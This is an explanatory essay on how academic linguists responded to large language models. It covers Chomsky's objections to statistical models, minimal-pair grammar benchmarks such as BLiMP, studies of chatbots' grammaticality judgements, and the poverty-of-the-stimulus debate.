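# How academic linguists responded to large language models, and what their response shows about predicting AI

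## Linguistics and language models before ChatGPT

Linguistics is the scientific study of human language, including its sounds, the structure of its words and sentences, what they mean, how children acquire them, and how language varies and changes. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and can use this ability to write prose and hold a conversation. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Linguists had little part in building them. Since the 1950s, some of the most influential linguists had argued that word prediction was the wrong way to study language and could not account for a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Such programs began to write fluent English in the late 2010s, and the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Linguists disagreed sharply about what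 the programs' success meant for those arguments, partly because they do not all have the same idea of what they are studying.

### What linguists study

Much of the disagreement is between three traditions. Generative grammar, which the American linguist Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, describes a speaker's knowledge of language as a mental system of rules that builds sentence structures. Usage-based linguists hold that people learn grammar from language use, with the same general abilities they bring to other learning. Computational linguistics uses computers to study language, and its engineering side, natural language processing (NLP), builds translation systems, speech recognisers and chatbots.

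| | Generative grammar | Usage-based linguistics | Computational linguistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find abstract principles, common to all languages, that explain their properties | Explain the structure of languages from general thinking and the needs of communication | Describe the patterns in recorded language well enough to predict new cases |
| Main data | Speakers' intuitions about which sentences are grammatical | How people interact and communicate | Large collections of speech and text, called corpora |
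| What a child acquires | An internal device that generates an infinite set of sentences | A conventional system for communicating, which each generation passes on | A grasp of which expressions occur where |

The table adapts a comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011), which calls the three outlooks essentialist, emergentist and externalist. The fit is loose for computational linguistics, since some of its practitioners start from generative rule systems, and many researchers in all three traditions mix the approaches.

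English speakers can say *I showed my pass to the guard* or *I showed the guard my pass*. The generative linguist Richard Larson argued in 1988 that both sentences have the same underlying structure, and that a rule moves *the guard* forward in the second, much as a rule turns an active sentence into a passive one. A usage-based linguist would more likely treat the second sentence as an example of a separate pattern, which children learn from many instances with verbs like *give*. A computational linguist might collect thousands of examples and build a model to predict which version a writer will choose.

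Generative grammar depends on a distinction Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who stops mid-sentence when the phone rings, or muddles a verb when drunk, still knows English. Linguists of every tradition set such slips aside, but they disagree about whether to do the same with the limits of memory. Hardly anyone can follow *Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day*, in which one clause interrupts another that itself interrupts a third. On the usual generative view, the sentence is grammatical but hard to process, and so would be a sentence with ten such layers. In 2007, Karlsson searched a large amount of text for this kind of nesting. He found that three layers were extremely rare and found no examples of four,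 and he saw no reason to call anything deeper than three grammatical.

Universal grammar is the inborn, language-specific knowledge or set of constraints that generative grammar attributes to every child. A baby born in Seoul and raised in Lyon will speak French like the neighbours' children, but a cat that hears the same French will never speak. The generative linguist Hornstein (1998) opened a summary of the idea in *Noam Chomsky* with "Fish swim, birds fly, people talk." Nobody doubts that people are born with something that cats lack, but there is a dispute over whether it is specific to language, as generative grammar holds, or a set of general abilities. The best-known argument for the generative view, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the speech they hear.

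Inductive bias is a broader notion from the study of learning. It means whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. A toddler who hears *dog* as a terrier runs past could take the word to mean that one terrier, anything that runs, or dogs. Toddlers mostly settle on dogs, though nothing they saw ruled out the other meanings. Any learner that goes beyond its examples, including a computer program, needs some inductive bias, and universal grammar, if it exists, is a very specific one.

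### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing*, the standard NLP textbook, defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far (Jurafsky and Martin 2026). Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole sentence. A system can meet this definition without being able to converse.

Take *The cat drinks milk*, with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives *the* a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a sentence, *cat* a probability of 0.01 after *the*, *drinks* 0.02 after *the cat*, and *milk* 0.3 after *the cat drinks*. Then

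P(the cat drinks milk) = 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. If *gravel* has a probability of 0.00001 in the place of *milk*, then *The cat drinks gravel* comes out at one in ten billion. Both figures are tiny, as they are for almost any sentence, and the useful information lies in the comparison: the first sentence is 30,000 times as probable as the second. The same model can also write. The program picks a next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes the probabilities afresh and repeats.

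Estimating the probabilities is hard. Counting how often each opening occurs in a corpus, and what follows it, soon fails because people keep producing new sentences. An n-gram model avoids this problem by looking back only a word or a few. The simplest version, the bigram model, looks back one word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with 9,332 sentences from users of an early computer system for finding restaurants in Berkeley. In those sentences, *I* occurs 2,533 times and is followed by *want* 827 times, so the model sets the probability of *want* after *I* at 827/2,533, or about 0.33.

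With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model that predicts each word from the previous two needs a thousand trillion probabilities, and most of the three-word sequences never appear in any corpus. Engineers therefore "smooth" the counts, moving a little probability from the sequences that occurred to those that did not. The generated text tends to be coherent for only a few words at a time. A three-word model trained on Jane Austen's novels produced "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

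A neural network, by contrast, is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program compares the network's prediction with the word that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable, repeating this throughout the corpus. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. A network trained on text containing *dog drinks* and *cat drinks* can therefore extend the pattern to *poodle drinks* even if that phrase never appeared in the corpus, whereas an n-gram model would have little basis for predicting it.

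Before 2017 the usual design for this purpose was the recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of everything so far. Earlier words tend to fade from the summary. The computational linguist Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, calls this a mathematical bias towards short-distance dependencies, which is an inductive bias in the sense above. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reprint a sample that one such network produced in 2011: "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests". The network's developers thought the sample surprisingly good.

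The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, takes a weighted average over all the words so far for each new word, instead of relying on the summary. The weights depend on the word it is processing, so when it reaches a verb it can use information directly from a subject many words back. The computation also runs in parallel, which made it practical to train on far more text.

From then on, much of the improvement came from scale. Performance depends mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computing, and it improves fairly predictably as these grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so that a developer with four times the computing should double both. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion word pieces. Large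 models also turned out to be useful for more than prediction. Hao explains that a good enough predictor, given the words *The Italian translation of "The cats saw the dogs" is*, will continue with a correct Italian sentence, because that is what most probably comes next. Companies turned such models into chat assistants by training them further on instructions and on people's judgements of their answers.

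### How the two fields parted

Word prediction is older than generative grammar. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and worked out how well one or two letters predict the next. In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon applied the method to English words. Statistics also had a place in linguistics at that time. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

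In 1957, Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* used the sentence *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* to argue that being grammatical is not the same as being probable. Chomsky also objected to models that predict each word from the few words before it. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb agrees with *keys*, and a model limited to fewer than five words at a time cannot connect the two. A longer limit does not solve the problem, because a speaker can always put more words in between. Chomsky also proved that no device with a finite memory can handle clauses nested inside clauses without limit. The proof is sound, but it applies to English only if English allows unlimited nesting. Generative grammar holds that speakers' underlying knowledge of English does allow it, but Karlsson's evidence suggests that one could not learn this from observing what people write.

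During the 1960s the objection widened from n-grams to the whole statistical approach. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that observed use of language "surely cannot constitute the subject-matter of linguistics", and in 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one". Jurafsky and Martin credit his arguments with leading many linguists and computational linguists to ignore statistical work for decades. American funding for machine translation also collapsed after a committee under the engineer John Pierce issued the ALPAC report on the subject in 1966.

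Fred Jelinek, one of the main figures in this separation, nearly became a linguist. As a doctoral student in information theory, he sat in on Chomsky's lectures in 1961 and wanted to change to linguistics. The linguist Mark Liberman recounts in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* that Jelinek's adviser made him finish his doctorate first. Jelinek then took a post at Cornell, where the linguist Charles Hockett had offered to work with him on applying information theory to language, but he arrived to find that Hockett had given this up and was composing operas. Jelinek went on to lead the speech recognition group at IBM. In the 1970s that group and, independently, James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University built speech recognisers on n-grams. The IBM group also gave the term "language model" its present use. People attribute to Jelinek the famous remark that the recogniser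 improved every time he fired a linguist.

Most of NLP still ran on hand-written rules, and many researchers expected linguists to supply them. The rules were hard to maintain and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, offered no principled way of choosing between the several readings that most sentences have. Statistical methods did, and by about 1990 there was enough digital text to use them. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the field's main conference were statistical in 1990 and that nearly all were ten years later. In 1996 Steven Abney joked that anyone at the conference banquet who did not know the statistical vocabulary "risks being mistaken for kitchen help". Researchers now measured progress by scores on shared test sets, and the rare constructions that matter most to syntacticians have almost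 no effect on those scores.

Some of the researchers behind the statistical revival had misgivings. Kenneth Church, who had helped to start it, argued in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that his generation had dealt with the easy facts, which short n-grams can capture, and that students would need Chomsky's objections once these ran out. He expected a return to rules and logic in the 2010s. Students did rebel, but they turned to neural networks, which moved the field further from linguistic theory than n-grams had. Martin Kay, a computational linguist of the older school, had called the statistics of neighbouring words an "ignorance model" in 2005. He thought they stood in for knowledge of the world that nobody knew how to program, and that people should expect little of them.

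The dispute became public in 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models. Chomsky replied that the field had a new idea of success: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." He compared such work to simulating the dance of bees without asking why bees dance. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google who had worked on logical rules for about fourteen years before turning to probabilistic models, answered with an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. The title refers to two cultures that Leo Breiman had described in statistics in 2001. Members of the first culture assume that a fairly simple mechanism produced the data, and try to estimate it. Members of the second look for any function that predicts well, however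 complicated, and do not expect it to resemble the mechanism in nature. Norvig thought Chomsky was objecting to the second culture.

Norvig conceded that Markov's kind of model cannot cover all of English, that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one by one, and that engineering success is evidence for a scientific theory but not proof. He argued that understanding language is inherently a problem of probability, because a listener has to work out what a speaker most likely meant from a noisy and ambiguous signal. His evidence that scientists normally aim for accurate modelling was less convincing. He went through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes and judged that every item leaned that way, but he was the only judge and admitted he might be biased. Better models could not settle the dispute in any case, because a linguist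 who wants to know why languages have the structure they have can grant that a program predicts English perfectly and still think it does nothing to answer that question.

### The episode in dates

- **2016:** Tal Linzen and colleagues test a recurrent network on grammar, with sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet, and find that it has picked up the beginnings of subject–verb agreement.
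- **2019 and 2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-2 and then the much larger GPT-3, transformers that write fluent paragraphs and, in the case of GPT-3, carry out many tasks from a written prompt.
- **2021:** The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues describe language models as "stochastic parrots".
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi declares that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Chomsky and two co-authors dismiss ChatGPT in the *New York Times*, and other generative linguists publish replies to Piantadosi.
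- **2025:** The linguist Cristiano Chesi warns of a crisis in generative grammar in an article to which other researchers, Hao among them, publish responses.
- **2026:** *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints Futrell and Mahowald's case for a middle position, together with more than forty pages of commentaries from other researchers and a reply.

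## Does predicting words amount to knowing grammar?

Chomsky's best-known argument that it does not rests on two strings of words: *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, and the same words backwards, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Neither makes sense, but English speakers hear the first as a sentence and the second as a jumble. The argument in *Syntactic Structures* goes like this:

1. Probably nobody had ever said or written either string, or any part of one.
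2. A statistical model can judge a string only by how often it, or its parts, have occurred.
3. Any such model must therefore treat the two strings alike, as "equally 'remote' from English".
4. Speakers can tell them apart, so knowing which sentences are grammatical must be something other than knowing which are probable.

The second step of the argument is the weak one. Hao points out that a model gives all unseen strings the same probability only if it counts whole sentences, and nobody builds language models that way, for the reason Chomsky gave.

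The computer scientist Fernando Pereira ran the numbers in 2000. His model looked back only one word, but it also used a small set of word classes, which the training procedure extracted from newspaper text. The probability of *ideas* after *green* was then

P(ideas | green) = Σ P(class | green) × P(ideas | class),

summed over all the classes. If words of a certain class often follow *green*, and *ideas* belongs to that class, the pair gets a reasonable probability even if it never occurs in the text. The model made *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Norvig, who gave this figure in his 2011 essay, repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books from before 1955, so that Chomsky's own sentence could not have slipped into the data. He still got a ratio of about 10,000.

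Hao thinks such results refute Chomsky's wording but not his point. In 1969 Chomsky explained that his target was a "narrowly Humean" theory of how people acquire language, which he attributed to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Under that theory, a person's language could contain only sentences the person had already encountered. The theory lacked an account of induction, the step from sentences heard to sentences never heard. On this reading, Chomsky claimed only that a probability model needs such an account, and every real language model has one of some kind. This defence fits the 1969 text well but the 1957 text less well, because there Chomsky wrote of "any statistical model".

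Another claim in *Syntactic Structures* has held up better. Chomsky predicted that if one ranked all strings of a given length by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout the list. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, which assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired*. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

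Any model that gives an ungrammatical string some probability will rank some grammatical sentences below it, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025). Suppose a model gives an ungrammatical string a probability of one in a billion. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so at most a billion strings can be at least that probable. If English has no longest sentence, it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and all but a billion at most must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. So a sentence's probability does not measure its grammaticality, and nobody in the present dispute thinks it does. They disagree about whether a system that works with probabilities can have grammatical knowledge, and how anyone could find out.

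### What a model trained on strings can represent

Many linguists regard the matter as closed. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries on their article, reconstruct the reasoning in four steps and call it the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models, like the n-gram models before them, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
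3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in the sense of step 1.

They reject the inference to step 4. A system that learns from strings may still represent something other than strings, just as children learn from a stream of sound and end up with more than patterns of sound. A system that produces probabilities can do this too. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule for building phrases has a probability. One rule might combine *the keys* and *to the cabinet* into *the keys to the cabinet*, with a probability of 0.2. The probability of a sentence's structure is the product of the probabilities of all the rules used to build it, so the grammar produces probabilities, as a language model does, while working entirely with nested phrases. Programs can learn this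 kind of hidden structure from plain text.

Some people come close to making the argument that Futrell and Mahowald call a strawman. In a commentary, Johan Bolhuis and his co-authors call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from external strings, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures recursively. Futrell and Mahowald reply that even if all of this were true of the models and the mind, the conclusion would not follow. Their argument shows only that a model could learn such structure, and they say themselves that experiments must determine whether a particular model has.

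The generative linguist Roni Katzir has an objection that does not depend on the four steps. People can tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one, and he considers this distinction "entirely foreign" to language models. A model assigns each sentence a single probability. Bad grammar lowers that probability, but so does anything else unusual about the sentence, from rare words to a bizarre topic.

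### Pairs of sentences

The usual way round this is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. Researchers give the model *The keys to the cabinet* and compare the probabilities of *are* and *is* as the next word. The context is the same for both, so the subject matter cannot favour either. A fuller version also varies the subject. The probabilities in this table are invented:

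| Context | *is* | *are* |
|---|---|---|
| *The key to the cabinet …* | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| *The keys to the cabinet …* | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The model passes in both rows. Comparing the numbers within each column guards against the explanation that one verb form is more common in English. A bigram model predicts the verb from the word *cabinet* alone, so it would have the same numbers in both rows and fail one of them.

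GPT-2 did well on real sentences of this type, in results that Futrell and Mahowald reprint. It assigned the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular subject. When the researchers held the verb fixed and changed the subject, *is* was always more probable after a singular subject, and *are* was more probable after a plural subject in 95% of cases. People choose the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

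Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg had applied this test to recurrent neural networks in 2016, using sentences from Wikipedia. When they trained a network specifically to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural, it made errors in under 1% of cases. It did worse when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, as *cabinet* does. A network they trained only to predict words made far more such errors.

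In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which covers a wide range of English grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes it as 67 grammatical phenomena in 12 categories, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each phenomenon. A program generated the pairs, and English speakers then checked them. A typical pair is *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. In the first round of tests, an n-gram model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 61% of pairs, and GPT-2 did so in a little over 80%. Individual people agreed with the official answers in about 89%.

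Larger models have not scored much higher on BLiMP. In the 2025 tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters, both reached roughly 80% on a mixture of BLiMP and similar sets. Some of the remaining gap must be due to the benchmark answers, since people do not fully agree with them either. BLiMP also does not control for how common short word sequences are, and Futrell and Mahowald note that n-gram models do fairly well on parts of it for that reason. A good score on those parts is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. Better evidence comes from inside the models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that result from a study of seven models of up to 7.2 billion parameters. If the models had only memorised word sequences, there would be no obvious reason for different types of agreement to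 share units.

The linguist Evelina Leivada and her co-authors object to testing a model's grammar by comparing two versions of a sentence. They argue that people can call a sentence ungrammatical without seeing a better version, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They also argue that if probability reflected grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

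Hu and colleagues answer with a simple theory of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message in mind, *m*. Usually the speaker puts it into words correctly, but with a small probability ε makes an error, of which there are *K* possible kinds. Then, approximately,

P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one error) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, leaving only the effect of grammar. If speakers err once in 100 sentences (ε = 0.01) and there are 50 possible errors (K = 50), the correct version is 5,000 times as probable as the faulty one, however strange the message. If the two sentences have different messages, the message probabilities don't cancel. *He went to the store herself* could well be more probable than *Cordelia went to the store herself*, because people write about "he"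 so much more often than about Cordelia.

They tested the theory's predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair rose and fell together, as they should if both depend on the message. Pairs with a wider gap in probability also tended to have a wider gap in people's ratings. But when they pooled all the English sentences, no probability cut-off reliably separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. A random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The theory predicts this result, which matches the scattered list Chomsky described, so the lack of a cut-off is not evidence that models lack grammatical knowledge. Leivada's other observation still holds, because a speaker can judge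 a single sentence and a raw probability is not enough to do that.

### Asking instead of measuring

Linguists can ask a chat model to judge a sentence, as they ask people. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, did this with ChatGPT and two of its immediate predecessors, davinci-002 and davinci-003. They wrote 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, on eight points of grammar, and asked the models about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked each question ten times, which gave 2,400 answers across the three models.

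The models were right 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Three quarters of their answers were "yes", and no model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. About a fifth of the time, a model changed its answer when asked the same question again. Eighty English speakers then took the same test, ten for each point of grammar. They did far better on the ungrammatical sentences, gave steadier answers and improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues explained the models' failure with Chomsky's argument that grammaticality cannot depend on what is in a corpus or on what is probable. In their view, a language model has only those to go on.

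Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, measured the probabilities of the same sentences. They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the point of grammar at issue. Both davinci models now scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, the nesting of clauses inside clauses, where people had also scored below chance, at 47%. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had tended to accept it (the correlations between surprise and acceptance were −0.74 and −0.67).

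Hu and colleagues also found problems with the official answers. Dentella's team counted *themselves* as an error when it refers to one person, but many English speakers use it that way, and one group of participants accepted all of those sentences. Another supposed error, *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, was accepted by 43% of people. The models also faced a slightly different task, since people pressed one of two keys and the models answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the human wording, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model but davinci-002. The two davinci models still performed at chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, even by Dentella's marking.

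Davinci had almost perfect scores by one method and very poor ones by the other, so its probabilities contained grammatical information that it could not use to answer a question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the "inarticulate gap", a term it takes from work by Siyuan Song and colleagues. They compared both methods on the same English pairs and found the gap in models that had already gone through the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

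Linguists disagree about whether to measure a model's knowledge of grammar by asking it questions or by examining the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Futrell and Mahowald note that many generative linguists have described this knowledge as a formal grammar, which could not answer a question asked in English. Dentella's team had anticipated this kind of reply. They wrote that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for machines, the claim that machines have human-like language can never be shown to be wrong. That complaint is fair in general but weaker here, because models could also have failed the probability test, as older networks did. From GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards, the models passed the test that Dentella's team had chosen.

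### Harder questions for newer models

The critics then turned to harder tests. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, examined o3-mini, a smaller relative of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They report that it passed tests that depend on surface features, such as counting the letters in *strawberry*, but failed to generalize basic rules of phrase structure. One task was to draw a tree diagram, in the style of Chomsky's Minimalist syntax, for *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*. (The sentence is a verb short, since it does not tell us what the nurse did to the doctor.)

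In another prompt, *glart* was a made-up word for both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing. The question was whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Such puzzles are modeled on sentences like *Rats rats rat rat rats*, which means that rats whom other rats betray also betray rats. Generative linguists accept such sentences, but hardly anyone else does. On that pattern, the fourth word of the glart sentence should not end in *s*. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer because the prompt doesn't specify whether the verb takes an object or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They tried it on the newest ChatGPT and Claude models in early 2026 anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy's team wanted and added that it might change if the verb's subject and object were swapped. Futrell and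 Mahowald admit that one prompt proves little.

In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan rejects the standard altogether. He thinks use is what counts. His five-year-old talks very well but cannot draw a tree diagram or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Lupyan also informally tested Chomsky's old distinction between being grammatical and being meaningful. He had people and GPT-5 write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, and the human writers then rated the results. Two of the sentences were *Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins* and *Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle*. The raters found the two sets about equally meaningless, and he found no significant difference in how well they could tell who had written which. The exercise was small, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there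 is none, but GPT-5 could evidently do what Katzir considers foreign to such systems.

Lupyan got different results in preliminary tests on models trained only to predict text. These models could write implausible sentences, such as *A cat barks at the dog*, but had trouble writing ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. The ability to write these seemed to appear after a little further training on instructions, even though the instructions contained no grammaticality judgements. Generalizing about "language models" from only the text-prediction models or only the instruction-trained ones is therefore risky.

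In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to rate, from 1 to 7, seven sentences that Dentella, Leivada and co-authors had used to show that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 misjudge grammar. The ratings went against the supposedly correct answer for six of them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60, and at 0.89 when the prompt told it to answer as a usage-based linguist. When the prompt described an expert in generative syntax, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave the textbook answer for five of the seven. Seven sentences are too few for the exact correlations to be reliable. The human ratings matter more, because they mean a model could fail this test by agreeing with ordinary speakers.

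The same paper re-ran a set of comprehension questions, such as whether Mary was kissed, given that Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed them both. Human accuracy was 90% in the original study. In the new one, it was 85% when people could reread the statements and 73% when they could not. GPT-5 scored higher than both figures.

Researchers now also study models by asking them about grammar. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at UC Berkeley, asked several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. He told the university's Jason Pohl that the most advanced models "can reflect on how language is organized".

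### Icelandic and Irish

Most of these tests are in English, the language with the most text online. In *Linguistics Should Not Stop Worrying About Languages Other Than English*, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson accept that language models can be useful tools for linguists, but doubt that conclusions drawn from English carry over to other languages. They point to the models' failures in Icelandic, which has under half a million speakers, and note that early generative grammar was also criticized for relying on English.

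Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, tested agreement in 101 languages with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 42 models in each language depended strongly on how much of that language is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *Irish-BLiMP*, McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers write 1,020 pairs by hand, covering 11 features of Irish grammar. People were more accurate than every model on every feature, by 16.6% on average, and had trouble with different parts of the grammar than the models did.

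Futrell and Mahowald call the Icelandic failures genuine shortcomings, but they think English is enough to show that a general learner can acquire a language. They argue that because children learn all languages at about the same pace, it would be very surprising if networks could learn English but were unable in principle to learn Icelandic. This is a reasonable argument about what networks could learn, but by Futrell and Mahowald's own account, current networks still fall short in Icelandic. The argument also leaves open why children can learn from so much less text, and whether they need inborn constraints to do it.

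### Airplanes and birds

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, think both camps have been misusing grammaticality tests. Linguists designed these tests to study human competence, the knowledge behind what a speaker says. Callegari and Simonsen argue that language models did not acquire language as people do and have no competence in that sense, so the scores cannot measure it. Airplanes and birds both fly, but testing an airplane is no way to study feathers. They accept tests of performance, which measure how well a model does something. Their objection applies equally to Dentella's conclusion from low scores and Hu's from high ones.

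Danny Fox and Katzir had also argued that people make mistakes but their underlying knowledge is error-free, while a network has only its error-prone output. Futrell and Mahowald reply that nobody has observed human competence directly. Linguists infer it from judgements, and a judgement is a performance by someone who may be tired or distracted. They see no reason why researchers can't infer a network's competence from its behaviour in the same way. They add that researchers can also separate knowledge from its use inside a network, by distinguishing the information in its internal representations from the step that turns this information into output.

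Inferring grammatical competence from judgements about sentences is safer for people than for networks. A linguist who tests a few dozen speakers can assume that they all have the same kind of brain and learned English in roughly the same way, and that assumption fills in much that the judgements leave out. Researchers have to establish a network's mechanism separately, so experiments on its internal units bear on this dispute more directly than another set of test scores.

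## Can grammar be learned from text alone?

Nobody writes the rules of English into a language model. Whatever grammar it has, it acquired from text, and this bears on the main argument for universal grammar, the poverty of the stimulus. Linguists have put that argument in many ways. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, listed thirteen separate claims that writers mix together under the name, from the speed at which children learn to the slips of the tongue in the speech they hear. They chose the version they thought strongest and set it out in five steps:

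1. Children learn their first language either by data-driven learning, which means generalizing from experience as they do in other areas of life, or by innately primed learning, which draws on inborn information specific to language.
2. A data-driven learner can never learn anything for which it lacks crucial evidence.
3. Children do learn things about their language for which they lack crucial evidence.
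4. So children do not learn their language by data-driven learning.
5. So they learn it by innately primed learning.

Step 2 is true by definition and the reasoning is valid. Pullum and Scholz accepted step 1 for the sake of argument, so only step 3 was left to dispute.

The most famous case for step 3 is the English yes/no question. A child who hears *The dog is hungry* and *Is the dog hungry?* could infer either of two rules. The structural rule moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as *is*, *can* or *will*) of the main clause to the front. The word-order rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They give different results only for sentences like *The dog that is in the corner is hungry*, which the structural rule turns into *Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?* and the word-order rule turns into *Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?* Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested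 children aged three to five in 1987 and found that they made many mistakes, but hardly ever the ones the word-order rule would produce. Chomsky held that a person could go through most of life without hearing a question that decides between the rules.

Pullum and Scholz looked for such questions. In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, they had to read only fifteen questions to find one. Recordings of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina contained *Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?* They also made a rough estimate of how many such questions a child in a poor American family hears by the age of three. The child hears about 10 million words, or 2.5 million utterances at four words each. About 30% of what parents say to children is questions, which makes 750,000, and if 1% of those are of the deciding kind, the child hears 7,500. If the estimate were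 ten times too high, the child would still hear 750.

Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that finding some evidence doesn't show there is enough. The 1% figure is rough, since it came from preliminary searches, partly of newspapers. But how much evidence is enough depends on the learner, and nobody can test this by controlling which sentences a child hears.

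### Networks as existence proofs

Researchers can use a neural network to test the claim that children hear too little evidence to learn the structural rule without inborn grammar. If a network with no inborn grammar learns the rule from only what a child might hear, that evidence was sufficient, perhaps because other sentences gave indirect clues. This is called an existence proof because one working example refutes a claim of impossibility. It challenges the premise that a data-driven learner needs to hear the questions that would settle which rule is right. Pullum and Scholz accepted that premise and argued that children do hear those questions.

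To show that a grammatical rule can be learned from text alone, researchers need a network without built-in knowledge of language, training text no richer than the language a child hears, and a test that the network cannot pass without learning the rule. Even then, the result shows only that children could have learned the rule from the evidence. They might still have been born with it.

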